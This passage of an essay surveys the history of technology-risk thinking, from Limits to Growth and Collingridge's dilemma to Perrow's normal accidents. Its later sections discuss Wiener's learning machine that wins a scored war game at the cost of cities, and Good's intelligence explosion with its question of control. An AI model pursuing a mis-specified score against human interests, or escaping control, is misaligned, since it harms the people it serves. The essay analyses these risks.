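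The Sussex researchers were right that the result depends heavily on this assumption. If growth is exponential and the ceiling can rise only in steps, growth will eventually reach the ceiling. However, continuous progress doesn't happen by itself. Engineers develop a substitute for a metal when its price rises, but nobody develops a substitute for a pesticide until somebody suspects it is harmful. Although resources were what ran out in the standard run, MIT's case is therefore stronger for pollution, where the warning comes late, than for resources, where prices give some warning in advance.

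The Sussex group also rejected zero growth as an ideal, partly because poor countries needed development. By 1976 the Club of Rome had moved closer to this position. Time reported that the club now thought selective growth could narrow the gap between rich and poor.

### The model and the record

Meadows and colleagues expected world population to reach about 7 billion around the turn of the century. MacNeil notes that it passed that number about eight years later than they had projected.

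Other researchers have compared the whole model with data. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner found that thirty years of figures matched the standard run quite well. In a 2021 comparison by the econometrician Gaya Herrington, the data best fitted a run with twice the original resources, which ends in a collapse from pollution, and a run with very rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline. In both, industrial growth stops around the present or soon after. In 2022 she described the model as "still prescient" in Earth4All's *The Limits to Growth model*. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data and again obtained overshoot and collapse, with some peaks higher and a few years later.

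These results are less alarming than they sound. Most of the runs look much alike until growth stops, so a good match up to now is weak evidence of which one the world is following. Herrington's two best fits, for example, end very differently. The coming years will be a much better test than the last fifty. Meadows and colleagues wrote that their model was valid only up to the point where growth ends, because they could not guess how people would behave during a collapse. *Beyond the Limits*, their 1992 sequel, describes a collapse "within another few decades" if nothing changes, and a few decades have now passed.

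The idea of overshoot doesn't depend on the World3 model, and chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are a clearer example. Manufacturers introduced them around 1930, and the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland were the first to suspect, in 1974, that they destroyed ozone. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, two years after British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The gases last so long in the atmosphere that scientists expect the hole to persist until about the 2060s.

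### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge turned the problem of delay into a general argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets it out as a formal dilemma. Its steps are roughly these:

1. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about the effects and must be able to change the technology.
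2. While the technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so.
3. Once the effects are obvious, people know enough, but change has become expensive, difficult and slow.
4. People therefore cannot easily control the technology at either stage.

More research at the start would reduce the ignorance in step 2 only a little. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, many effects become evident only when people use a technology on a large scale and build their social and economic lives around it. This widespread use also makes the technology difficult and expensive to change, because other technologies come to depend on it.

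Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have changed its design and the rules for its use, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Seventy years later these effects were obvious, but roads, suburbs, refineries and jobs all depended on the car.

Lead in petrol fits only the second half of this account. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and within two years workers who made the additive had died of lead poisoning. Public health experts warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison everyone else. The Surgeon General's committee found no good reason to prohibit the product but asked for further studies, which the industry largely paid for. The United States did not begin to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s, and it finished in 1996. People had evidence of harm early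 on, but not enough to stop the sale of a profitable product. Collingridge said only that early knowledge is insufficient "to warrant" control, and how much knowledge is sufficient depends on whether critics must prove harm or manufacturers must prove safety.

Croy argues that the dilemma overlooks most technologies, which are neither completely mysterious nor completely entrenched, and whose effects people can predict with partial reliability. Forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was much easier than forecasting those of the petrol car in 1908. The history of chlorofluorocarbons supports his argument. Molina and Rowland used laboratory chemistry to predict the damage from these gases more than ten years before anyone saw the ozone hole, and the United States banned most spray cans that used them in 1978. But production for other uses continued, so an accurate early prediction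 led to only partial control.

Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that people will always make mistakes, and he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they can correct, meaning mistakes that they can discover quickly and cheaply, that cost little while they last, and that they can fix quickly and cheaply. He also advised them to keep their options open and to prefer systems that are easy to control. He admitted that following this advice usually costs money.

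Croy replies that nobody can tell how much of this flexibility is needed without some idea of what might go wrong. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it. He adds that future mistakes may be trivial, and that a problem may be so urgent that a less flexible solution is better, as in the search for a treatment for AIDS. He concludes that developers who know very little should pursue several designs, at least some of them easy to correct.

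Collingridge's advice is still useful, although this is a good objection to putting flexibility above everything else. A chemist can measure how long a pesticide lasts in soil without knowing which animals it might harm. If two pesticides work equally well and one breaks down in weeks while the other lasts for years, the short-lived one is safer against unforeseen problems. The same reasoning favours a power station that takes three years to build over one that takes fifteen. Collingridge's rule works best for choosing between otherwise similar options, and it gives less guidance when the flexible option is much worse or much more expensive. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) finds that recent writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his work in depth.

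### Assessing technology in advance

Governments mostly tried to improve the forecasts instead, through technology assessment, the systematic study of a technology's likely effects before or during its adoption. Meadows and colleagues wanted society to ask three questions before adopting any technology widely: what its physical and social side effects would be, what social changes it would need and how long these would take, and what limit growth would meet next if the technology succeeded.

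*The Limits to Growth* (1972) gave the Green Revolution, the introduction of high-yield crops with fertiliser and pesticides, as a case where it mattered to ask about a technology's social side effects beforehand. Its planners had wanted it to create jobs as well as food. In the Indian Punjab, where farmers owned fairly equal amounts of land, it did, and real wages in the eastern part rose by 16% between 1963 and 1968. In Mexico, where the programme began, a few large farms produced most of the additional food. Between 1950 and 1960 the average landless labourer's work fell from 194 days a year to 100, and his real income from $68 to $56. An assessor who knew who owned the land could have foreseen this without a long-range forecast.

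The United States had already begun to plan an institution for this work. In 1969 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Brooks reported to the House science committee. The panel found that the companies and agencies that assessed a technology usually had an interest in it and looked mainly at the effects that concerned them. It recommended new bodies to advise the president and Congress, with no power to ban or license anything. It also wanted decision-makers to count reversibility as a major benefit and irreversibility as a major drawback. Collingridge gave similar advice eleven years later.

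Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it "early indications" of technology's good and bad effects, and the office opened in 1974. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board, and congressional committees requested most of its studies. It produced about 750, on subjects from nuclear war to genetic testing. One of the best known was a 1984 paper on missile defence in space by the physicist Ashton Carter. His conclusion that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base policy on angered supporters of President Reagan's programme.

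The Republican majority that won Congress in 1994 wanted to cut spending, starting with Congress's own budget. It stopped funding the office, which cost about $20 million a year, and the office closed in September 1995. The office was meant to give early warning, but critics had complained that its larger studies took so long that some appeared after Congress had voted. Its work still gave legislators independent advice that they could not easily get elsewhere, and several European parliaments set up similar offices. But committees usually ask for studies of subjects that are already controversial, so the office seldom had the chance to find a harm that nobody suspected.

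### Aspirin and the automobile

Kahn, Brown and Martel thought stopping growth was more dangerous than continuing it, and they also opposed making innovators prove that their products are safe. (Jonas later defended a version of that burden of proof for cases where the stakes are ultimate.) In the Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation*, they accepted that assessments can be useful but said they had never seen one good enough to justify a claim to understand a project's first-, second- and third-order effects. A second-order effect is a consequence of a consequence, as when cars make suburbs possible. They wrote that people who searched for such effects often got the immediate ones wrong.

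They also thought that assessors paid too little attention to mistakes of omission (failing to do something useful) compared with mistakes of commission (doing something harmful). When a regulator approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified, but when a good drug is delayed, nobody knows which patients it would have saved.

Aspirin was their main example. It can cause stomach bleeding and ulcers, and they wrote that scientists still knew little about how it worked. They thought a company that tried to introduce it in the 1970s would probably fail to get approval, and the world would lose one of its most useful drugs. But the British pharmacologist John Vane had explained its main action in 1971. And in 1974 American regulators approved ibuprofen, a similar painkiller that can also cause stomach bleeding, so they were evidently able to weigh a known side effect against a benefit.

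Slow approval does cost lives when a drug is good, so the general point holds even though the example is weak. But slow approval also saves lives when a drug is harmful. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. In countries that had allowed it, thousands of women who took it in early pregnancy had babies with severe malformations. Kahn, Brown and Martel did not mention her, although a fair count of mistakes should include those that caution prevented.

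Their count is a little confused. They listed the 1969 American ban on cyclamates, a group of artificial sweeteners, as a mistake of commission because the government had acted on poor evidence and cost industry an estimated $120 million. But a ban on a harmless product also deprives people of something useful, just as a refusal to approve aspirin would. The ban could therefore count as a mistake of either commission or omission, depending on whether one is classifying the government's action or the use of the product.

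They also imagined an 1890 assessment of the car that correctly predicted more than 50,000 American deaths a year. They argued that anyone who believed it would have banned the car, yet Americans accepted those deaths. Bermuda had a speed limit of 20 miles an hour and almost no fatal accidents except among cyclists, but most Americans did not want to drive that slowly.

Collingridge used the same example to argue that nobody could have made such a forecast, and Kahn, Brown and Martel agreed. They thought that even a good study would have failed to predict both the number of accidents and what people would put up with. The danger they described therefore depends on an unusual study, one that predicts the deaths perfectly and the benefits not at all. A study that predicted both might have recommended driving tests, seat belts and safer roads. The United States introduced national safety standards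 for cars only in the late 1960s, and deaths per mile driven have since fallen by about three-quarters. So the choice in 1890 was not simply whether to accept cars, and even seventy years later it was not too late to make driving much safer.

They had a more interesting argument about harm spread over a long time. Suppose society must choose between killing everyone in the next generation and killing one person in a thousand in each of the next thousand generations. If the population stays constant, the number of deaths is the same, but the first choice ends human history and the second might be undetectable. They were right that these are not equally bad. In an overshoot, however, the harm builds up unseen and then falls on one or two generations, so the delay does not dilute it.

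Kahn, Brown and Martel expected people to be able to prevent most genetic damage from radiation and chemicals within a century or so, which would make long-range estimates of it irrelevant. Brooks described a similar argument that economists made about money. At 7% a year, a dollar invested today becomes about thirty dollars in fifty years, so it makes sense to damage the environment now if repairing it then will cost less than thirty times as much as avoiding the damage now. Brooks pointed out that this works only if the repair is technically possible, and he listed things that later generations might not be able to replace, such as the genetic diversity of the main food crops. If the damage also grows by 7% a year, the investment will only keep up with it.

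## Machines too fast or too complex to correct

Norbert Wiener worried about machines that leave people only minutes or seconds to respond, unlike pesticides, whose harm may take decades to appear and which governments may then argue about for years. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people might be able to understand a machine's mistake, but too late to do anything about it. He was attacking the common belief that machines must always remain under control because they can produce only what people put into them.

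### Unforeseen moves and late criticism

Wiener's main example was a program for playing draughts (checkers) that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. At each turn, such a program scores every legal move. It counts things like pieces, mobility and command of the board, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights never change, an opponent who finds a trick that works can keep using it. Samuel's program also kept a record of past games and adjusted its weights to favour the positions that had led to wins.

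Wiener's book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) gives sample weights of 9 for command, 4 for mobility and 4 for pieces, and a second set of 10, 3 and 2. Suppose a capturing move gains two points for pieces and one for mobility, while a positional move gains one point for command. Under the first set, the capture scores 12 and the positional move 9. Under the second, the capture scores 7 and the positional move 10. After changing from the first set to the second, the program makes a move it would earlier have rejected, although nobody decided that it should.

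According to Wiener, a draughts program like Samuel's could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. He added in the book that Samuel was no expert and could win again with some instruction and practice. Wiener concluded that learning machines escape from "the completely effective control" of their makers. This claim is too strong if control includes the ability to stop the machine. Samuel could not foresee the program's moves, but losing at draughts did him no harm, and he could switch the computer off whenever he liked.

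Speed makes the lack of foresight more dangerous. Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually. But if this takes longer than the machine needs to finish its task, their criticism will come too late. He compared them to a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react.

A switch does not solve this problem, because an operator also needs a reason to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because his nerves do not transmit the position of his legs. Wiener also imagined the owner of an automatic bottle factory who goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Bottle-making is not especially fast, but the owner's information is slower than his machines. Wiener noted that the same trouble arises whenever two controllers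 work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

### Winning on points

Wiener also worried about the goals given to learning machines. A learning machine needs a test of success, and it gets better at whatever that test measures. The rules of draughts leave no doubt about who has won, but war has no such rules. Wiener thought that learning machines might well come to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Their designers could not train them on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them, so they would have to use a war game and invent a way of scoring it. If the scoring left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

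If the game awards ten points for each enemy missile destroyed and subtracts five for each friendly city lost, a war that destroys 200 missiles and costs 100 cities scores 1,500 points, while staying at peace scores zero. A machine trying to maximize its score would choose the war without malfunctioning or disobeying anyone.

Wiener found the same danger in old stories about magic that fulfils a request exactly as worded. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy orders a broom to fetch water, cannot remember the spell that stops it and almost drowns before his master returns. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son.

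In ordinary life people often ask for the wrong thing without disaster, because they can watch the results and change their minds. In *God and Golem*, Wiener described this as feedback that passes through us. When a machine works too fast for anyone to interfere, or when nobody can inspect it until it has finished, the designers have to get the goal right in advance. They must be sure, Wiener wrote in 1960, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". (The computer scientist Stuart Russell later built much of his case about AI on this sentence.)

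Wiener thought fail-safe devices, a popular remedy, were useful but inadequate. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks, but only if he has foreseen the explosion. Wiener preferred to keep a person involved. He wanted an automatic car to have a handle that let the driver take over, and he wanted an expert translator to correct and teach any translating machine. The handle helps only if the driver has time to reach it, so this remedy is least useful for the fastest machines. Wiener also suspected that some people liked machines because they could blame them for terrible decisions.

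He had little evidence that governments would go as far as he feared, and said only that he knew nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and the Soviet Union were considering learning machines for launching nuclear weapons. No public record shows that either country gave a learning machine that power. The Soviet Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, could pass on launch orders if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had stopped communicating. But it followed fixed rules, and in most accounts a duty crew made the final decision.

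### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* four months after Wiener's article, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the central passage. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

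Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper article with a headline about IBM's experts seeing no threat from electronic brains. IBM had an obvious interest in this conclusion because it sold computers, but IBM's Arthur Samuel also knew more about learning programs than almost anyone.

Whether Samuel was right about originality depends on what "put in" means. Everything his program did followed from its instructions and the games it had played. But he didn't know in advance what it would learn, and Wiener pointed out in *God and Golem* that if Samuel had known, he should have been able to beat it easily. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, also disagreed with Samuel's premise. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, Minsky (1967) called it a "false belief" that computers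 can do only what their programmers tell them to do. He argued that a programmer has to follow a precise grammar but may use it to express ideas that are not precise at all.

Samuel had a better case about will. Wiener had compared machines to clever Greek slaves who end up dominating their Roman masters, and had written that the catastrophe Samuel Butler foresaw, the dominance of the machine, was coming nearer. A slave has purposes of his own, and a draughts program has nothing of the kind. (Neither man was discussing a machine that redesigns itself, which I. J. Good took up five years later.)

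However, Wiener's arguments about speed and goals don't require machines to have a will. A machine without a will acts just as fast, and it will follow a bad scoring rule more reliably than a general who might have second thoughts. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions describes the war game rather well, since sacrificing a hundred cities follows from the programmer's chosen goal by rules the programmer specified. Samuel therefore refuted Wiener's comparison with slaves, but not his main argument.

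Samuel did not change his mind. In a 1962 article, he called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. Computers had done a great deal of good in those twenty years, but governments had not put learning machines in charge of nuclear weapons, so that record does not show what would have happened if they had.

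Samuel preferred an earlier paper in which Wiener had said that the dangers of machines came only from "our own stupidities and shortcomings". The war game is a fairly similar case, because the human error is in how the game is scored.

### Programs that nobody understands

Wiener's programmer loses track of a program because it learns. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out that programmers could also lose track of a program that did not learn, by altering it too many times. He devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to such "incomprehensible programs". His article *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) had already outlined the argument, giving as examples the Pentagon's war games and programs that selected bombing targets in Vietnam.

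A team may work on a program of this kind for many years. When something goes wrong, the programmers often patch the symptom without finding out exactly why it occurred. Then they move to other jobs, and by the time the program is in regular use, no single person or small group understands how it works. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, quotes Minsky as saying that after enough partly understood repairs, the programmer stops knowing what the program will do and begins to hope.

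A large program can still be comprehensible. Weizenbaum contrasted the Pentagon's programs with Dendral, which analysed chemical compounds, and Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. Dendral and Mathlab contained more specialised knowledge than many people with doctorates, but they rested on explicit theories, so a chemist who doubted a result could check it against the theory. A general who doubted a list of targets had nothing to check it against. Rosenberg added that comprehension depends on the person and the task, since a booking clerk may find an airline's reservation system clear while the analyst who has to modify it does not.

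Weizenbaum thought this meant that people would make decisions by rules none of them knew. They would also be unable to change the rules, because any substantial alteration might stop the program from working, and other activities would come to depend on it. Rough Type's *Eliza's world* quotes his warning that introducing computers into some activities may be an "irreversible commitment". Collingridge made a similar argument about the car, but a programmer has the additional difficulty that they may not understand the program they need to change. Engineers in 1980 knew how a car engine worked, even if replacing all the engines would have been very expensive.

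Weizenbaum's examples do not all support his argument. On 11 September 1971 a programming error destroyed 117 weather balloons that a satellite was monitoring, and he wrote that a similar error in a military system could launch nuclear missiles. This could happen only if designers had allowed a program to issue the order. He also described how officials had used the Pentagon's computers to falsify reports of secret bombing in Cambodia. The officials knew what the computers were doing, so this was a case of misuse.

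The "millennium bug" was a better test of Weizenbaum's claim that such programs were immune to change. Many old programs stored years as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. In the late 1990s companies and governments searched through decades of patched code, often without the people who had written it, and fixed most of the important faults. The programs could therefore be changed, but even with a known fault and a fixed deadline, the work cost hundreds of billions of dollars by common estimates.

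### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, studied the same kind of confusion in whole industrial systems, including the people who run them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people design and manage them. These systems have what he called interactive complexity and tight coupling.

A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or quickly understand. For example, one pipe may cool two machines, so a leak makes both fail and looks like two separate faults. Engineers can test each part, but a plant with 1,000 parts has about half a million pairs that could fail together and about 166 million groups of three, which is too many to test them all.

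Tight coupling means that there is little slack between one step and the next. The process cannot wait, the steps have to happen in a fixed order, and a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. Perrow classified systems by both properties:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Post offices, most factories | Dams, railways |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities, research firms | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, missile warning |

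Operators of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, such as a reactor, have to work out what is wrong before the damage spreads. A university can be just as confusing, but a dean who misunderstands a problem usually has weeks to find out. When a dam starts to fail, people have little time, but they generally know what is happening.

Perrow argued that no organisation could meet the demands of complexity and tight coupling at the same time. Complexity requires operators who can investigate and improvise, because no manual covers every combination of failures, while tight coupling requires operators who carry out a rehearsed procedure immediately.

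Adding safety devices does not necessarily help, since each one adds more possible interactions. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, the builders added metal plates late in the design as a safety measure. In October 1966 one came loose and blocked the coolant flow, and part of the fuel melted.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way a system is built, even if they happen rarely. This makes the theory hard to test, because a long period without an accident does not contradict it.

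### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed his theory while studying the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped. Maintenance workers had been trying to clear a blockage nearby, and water had probably leaked into an air line that operated valves. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left two of their valves closed after earlier maintenance, and a paper tag hid one of the lights that would have shown they were closed.

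Because the generators were no longer removing heat, pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and the water that cooled the core began to escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had signaled it to close.

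Another gauge seemed to confirm the operators' mistaken belief. As the reactor lost water, steam formed in the system and pushed the remaining water up into the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure. The tank appeared to be filling. The operators had been trained never to let it fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, which had come on automatically.

More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the printer recording the alarms had fallen more than two and a half hours behind. The operators didn't isolate the leaking valve for two hours and twenty minutes. Engineers learned only years later that about half of the core had melted. Very little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear effect on public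 health.

The operators were much like Wiener's patient with ataxia, since they had working pumps and valves but a false picture of the reactor. Each failure was minor, and a competent crew could have dealt with any one of them separately. The commission put much of the blame on poor training and confusing controls, but also found that the operators had made serious errors. Perrow thought these errors were visible only in hindsight, because the operators had acted reasonably on what they could see.

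The industry had more reason than the operators to expect the accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in about twenty minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors then urged it to warn its customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that the accident was therefore a management failure of a familiar kind. His argument is a strong objection to calling the accident unavoidable, but it does not show that the operators on duty, who did not know about the Davis-Besse incident, could have worked out what was wrong in time.

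### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

The American missile warning system was also complex, and the false alarms of 9 November 1979 and June 1980 all came from arrangements for testing it. In 1979, a simulated attack appeared on the live screens. In 1980, a faulty chip corrupted routine messages sent to the command posts partly to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, so a wrong digit was enough to turn one into a false warning.

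Crews reacted within minutes, but nothing connected the warning computers directly to the missiles. Officers had to confer first, and they could compare the warning with reports from radars and satellites. This step loosened the coupling at the most important point. The officers also had a lot of practice. A Senate report of October 1980 counted 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats in roughly the previous eighteen months.

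The warnings therefore support Perrow's view that complex systems produce failures nobody has planned for, but they also show that designers can make it possible to catch them. The Air Force later built a separate site for testing software, which removed the cause of the 1979 alarm. But an officer who has seen many false alarms may be too slow to believe a real one.

### Organisations that seldom fail

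In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did hazardous work but had few serious accidents. They observed air traffic controllers, an electricity company and the crews of American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, aircraft may land about once a minute on a moving deck crowded with fuel, weapons and people, many of them barely out of school.

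The group, whose work became known as high-reliability research, found that these organisations all trained constantly, had more than one person check each important step and treated small errors as warnings. On one carrier, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they praised the sailor in a formal ceremony.

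The carriers also seemed to solve Perrow's management problem. In quiet periods, officers gave orders through the usual chain of command. When flying was intense, authority passed to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Long training had given the crew the same priorities, so their officers could trust them to improvise.

The Navy's rate of serious flying accidents fell by roughly nine-tenths between the mid-1950s and the mid-1980s. This was partly due to better habits and partly due to carriers with an angled deck, which the Navy introduced from the 1950s. The angled deck let a pilot who missed the arresting wires take off again instead of crashing into parked aircraft. In Perrow's terms, this made landing less tightly coupled, so the fall in accidents supports his theory as well as that of his critics.

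Scott Sagan took Perrow's side after examining American nuclear operations, which looked like an ideal case for the Berkeley group because there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he described a long series of near-accidents, some involving the safeguards themselves. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them.

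Sagan also doubted that organisations learn as well as the Berkeley group suggested, because people who expect blame hide their mistakes and military secrecy keeps others from hearing about them. Perrow, who welcomed Sagan's book, added that the organisations in the Berkeley studies had the unusual advantages of generous budgets and constant practice, and that some were less complex or less tightly coupled than a reactor. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed these organisations could avoid accidents for ever, and that they had wanted to know how people achieved such good records.

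An organisation that has run for thirty years without a catastrophe could still have a true risk of almost 10% a year, because at that rate about one organisation in twenty would be equally lucky. Nuclear power has a longer record. The United States has had around a hundred reactors for most of the time since 1979, which adds up to several thousand years of operation, and no other core has melted there. This is good evidence that Perrow was too pessimistic about American plants, although the disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 show that the danger was real elsewhere.

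Perrow wanted countries to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he thought their possible disasters outweighed their benefits. He recommended only improvements for chemical plants and aircraft. The high-reliability researchers answer him better on reactors than on weapons. Plant operators can learn from thousands of small faults, as carrier crews learn from thousands of landings, but Wiener was right that nobody has that kind of experience of nuclear war.

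Officers have to learn from false alarms. On 28 October 1962, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape of a missile attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they briefly reported a real launch. In 1979 NORAD was still using equipment connected to its live displays to run simulated attacks.

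## Machines that improve or copy themselves

Between 1959 and 1986 a few writers considered machines that would design better machines or assemble copies of themselves. One success or one mistake would be enough to start a process that would continue without any more human decisions. By contrast, the harm from most accidents, such as a reactor meltdown, is limited by the fuel, poison or explosive that people have already put in place, and further harm needs another mistake.

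*The Limits to Growth* also describes self-reinforcing growth, but that growth depends on millions of people deciding to have children or build factories, and a government can try to change their minds. A machine that copies itself does not depend on such decisions.

Living things already spread like this. In 1859 Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits in Victoria to hunt, and within about fifty years rabbits had spread across most of southern Australia. Western Australia built a fence more than 1,800 kilometres long, but rabbits got past it before it was finished. In 1950 scientists released a virus that killed most of the rabbits, but the survivors' descendants became resistant. Farmers could shoot individual rabbits, but nobody could eradicate the population. Rabbits did less well in the tropical north, so this kind of growth has limits, but in Australia the limits came too late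 to prevent the damage.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In a report for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one. An "explosion" would follow that might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

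The best-known version of the argument comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper based on talks he had given in 1962 and 1963. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
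3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines would be better designers too, and could do the same again.
5. Machine intelligence would therefore increase very quickly, in an "intelligence explosion", and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good did not state step 4 separately, but his argument depends on it, because without it there would be only one improvement and no explosion. Step 3 is more plausible than it may look. If people can build a machine that designs better than they do, that machine should be able to improve on their work.

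Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had explained how people might get that far. He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of an ordinary baby would cost many times as much, but one with the latent intelligence of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

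In that essay, Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978. Three years later he was more cautious, calling it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his judgement of how hard the first machine would be to build. It does not refute his argument, which is about what would happen after that machine was built.

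### What might slow the explosion

Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, but designing a computer takes thousands of people, using tools and factories made by others. A machine cleverer than every individual engineer might still be a worse designer than the whole industry. Good partly answered this in his 1962 essay, noting that machines could exchange information much faster than committee members, who have to talk to each other. If so, several machines could work almost as one, though somebody would have to pay for them all.

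The physicist B. V. Bowden said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* quotes Good's reply that such a machine could probably be made ultraintelligent for double the cost. Good may have been right that a machine with genius would cost little more than one with ordinary intelligence, since Newton's brain was not much bigger than anyone else's. But Newton is at the upper end of observed intelligence, and nobody knows how much it would cost to build a machine far more intelligent than he was.

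In his notes to the 1962 essay, Good suggested that intelligence might have a ceiling because a brain with too many neurons could become impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations for the limits of human intelligence, such as the size of head that a body can carry, which would not apply to a machine. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. If there was one, he expected machines that would be "fantastically useful" for finding information and could write music and poetry, most of it uninspired.

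Even without a ceiling, improvement could slow down if each step is harder than the last. Suppose the first redesign adds 50 points to a machine's ability, the next 25, the next 12.5, and so on. The machine keeps improving but never gains more than 100 points in total. If each redesign instead increases its ability by 50%, ten redesigns make it about 58 times as able.

Computer chips give some idea of which is closer to the truth. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Ideas had clearly become harder to find. But chip density had doubled around twenty times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more research than the one before. If machines had been doing the research, and if each doubling had let them do more than 15% extra, the doublings would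 have come faster and faster. This is encouraging for Good's argument, although a faster chip does not automatically produce more research, and chips may be an unusually favourable example. (AI companies now try to measure how much of their research their own systems do.)

Physical work is a more definite obstacle. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor, and each later machine needs half as long as the one before. Ten generations of design take just under two years. If engineers also need a year to build each machine, the ten generations take about twelve years, and even instant design would save less than two of them. Experiments also cause delays. An editor of the book containing Good's 1962 essay added a note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time. His example was psychical research, though that may be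 intractable because psychic phenomena don't exist.

These delays matter less if a machine can improve by changing its program. Good noted in the same essay that programmers could already modify programs in minutes rather than weeks. An explosion is therefore more plausible if better programs are enough than if every improvement needs a new factory. Twelve years is still a very short time for governments to adjust to machines that surpass everyone alive, so Good's worry about control is reasonable even if the fastest version of his argument is wrong.

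### Asking the machine how to control it

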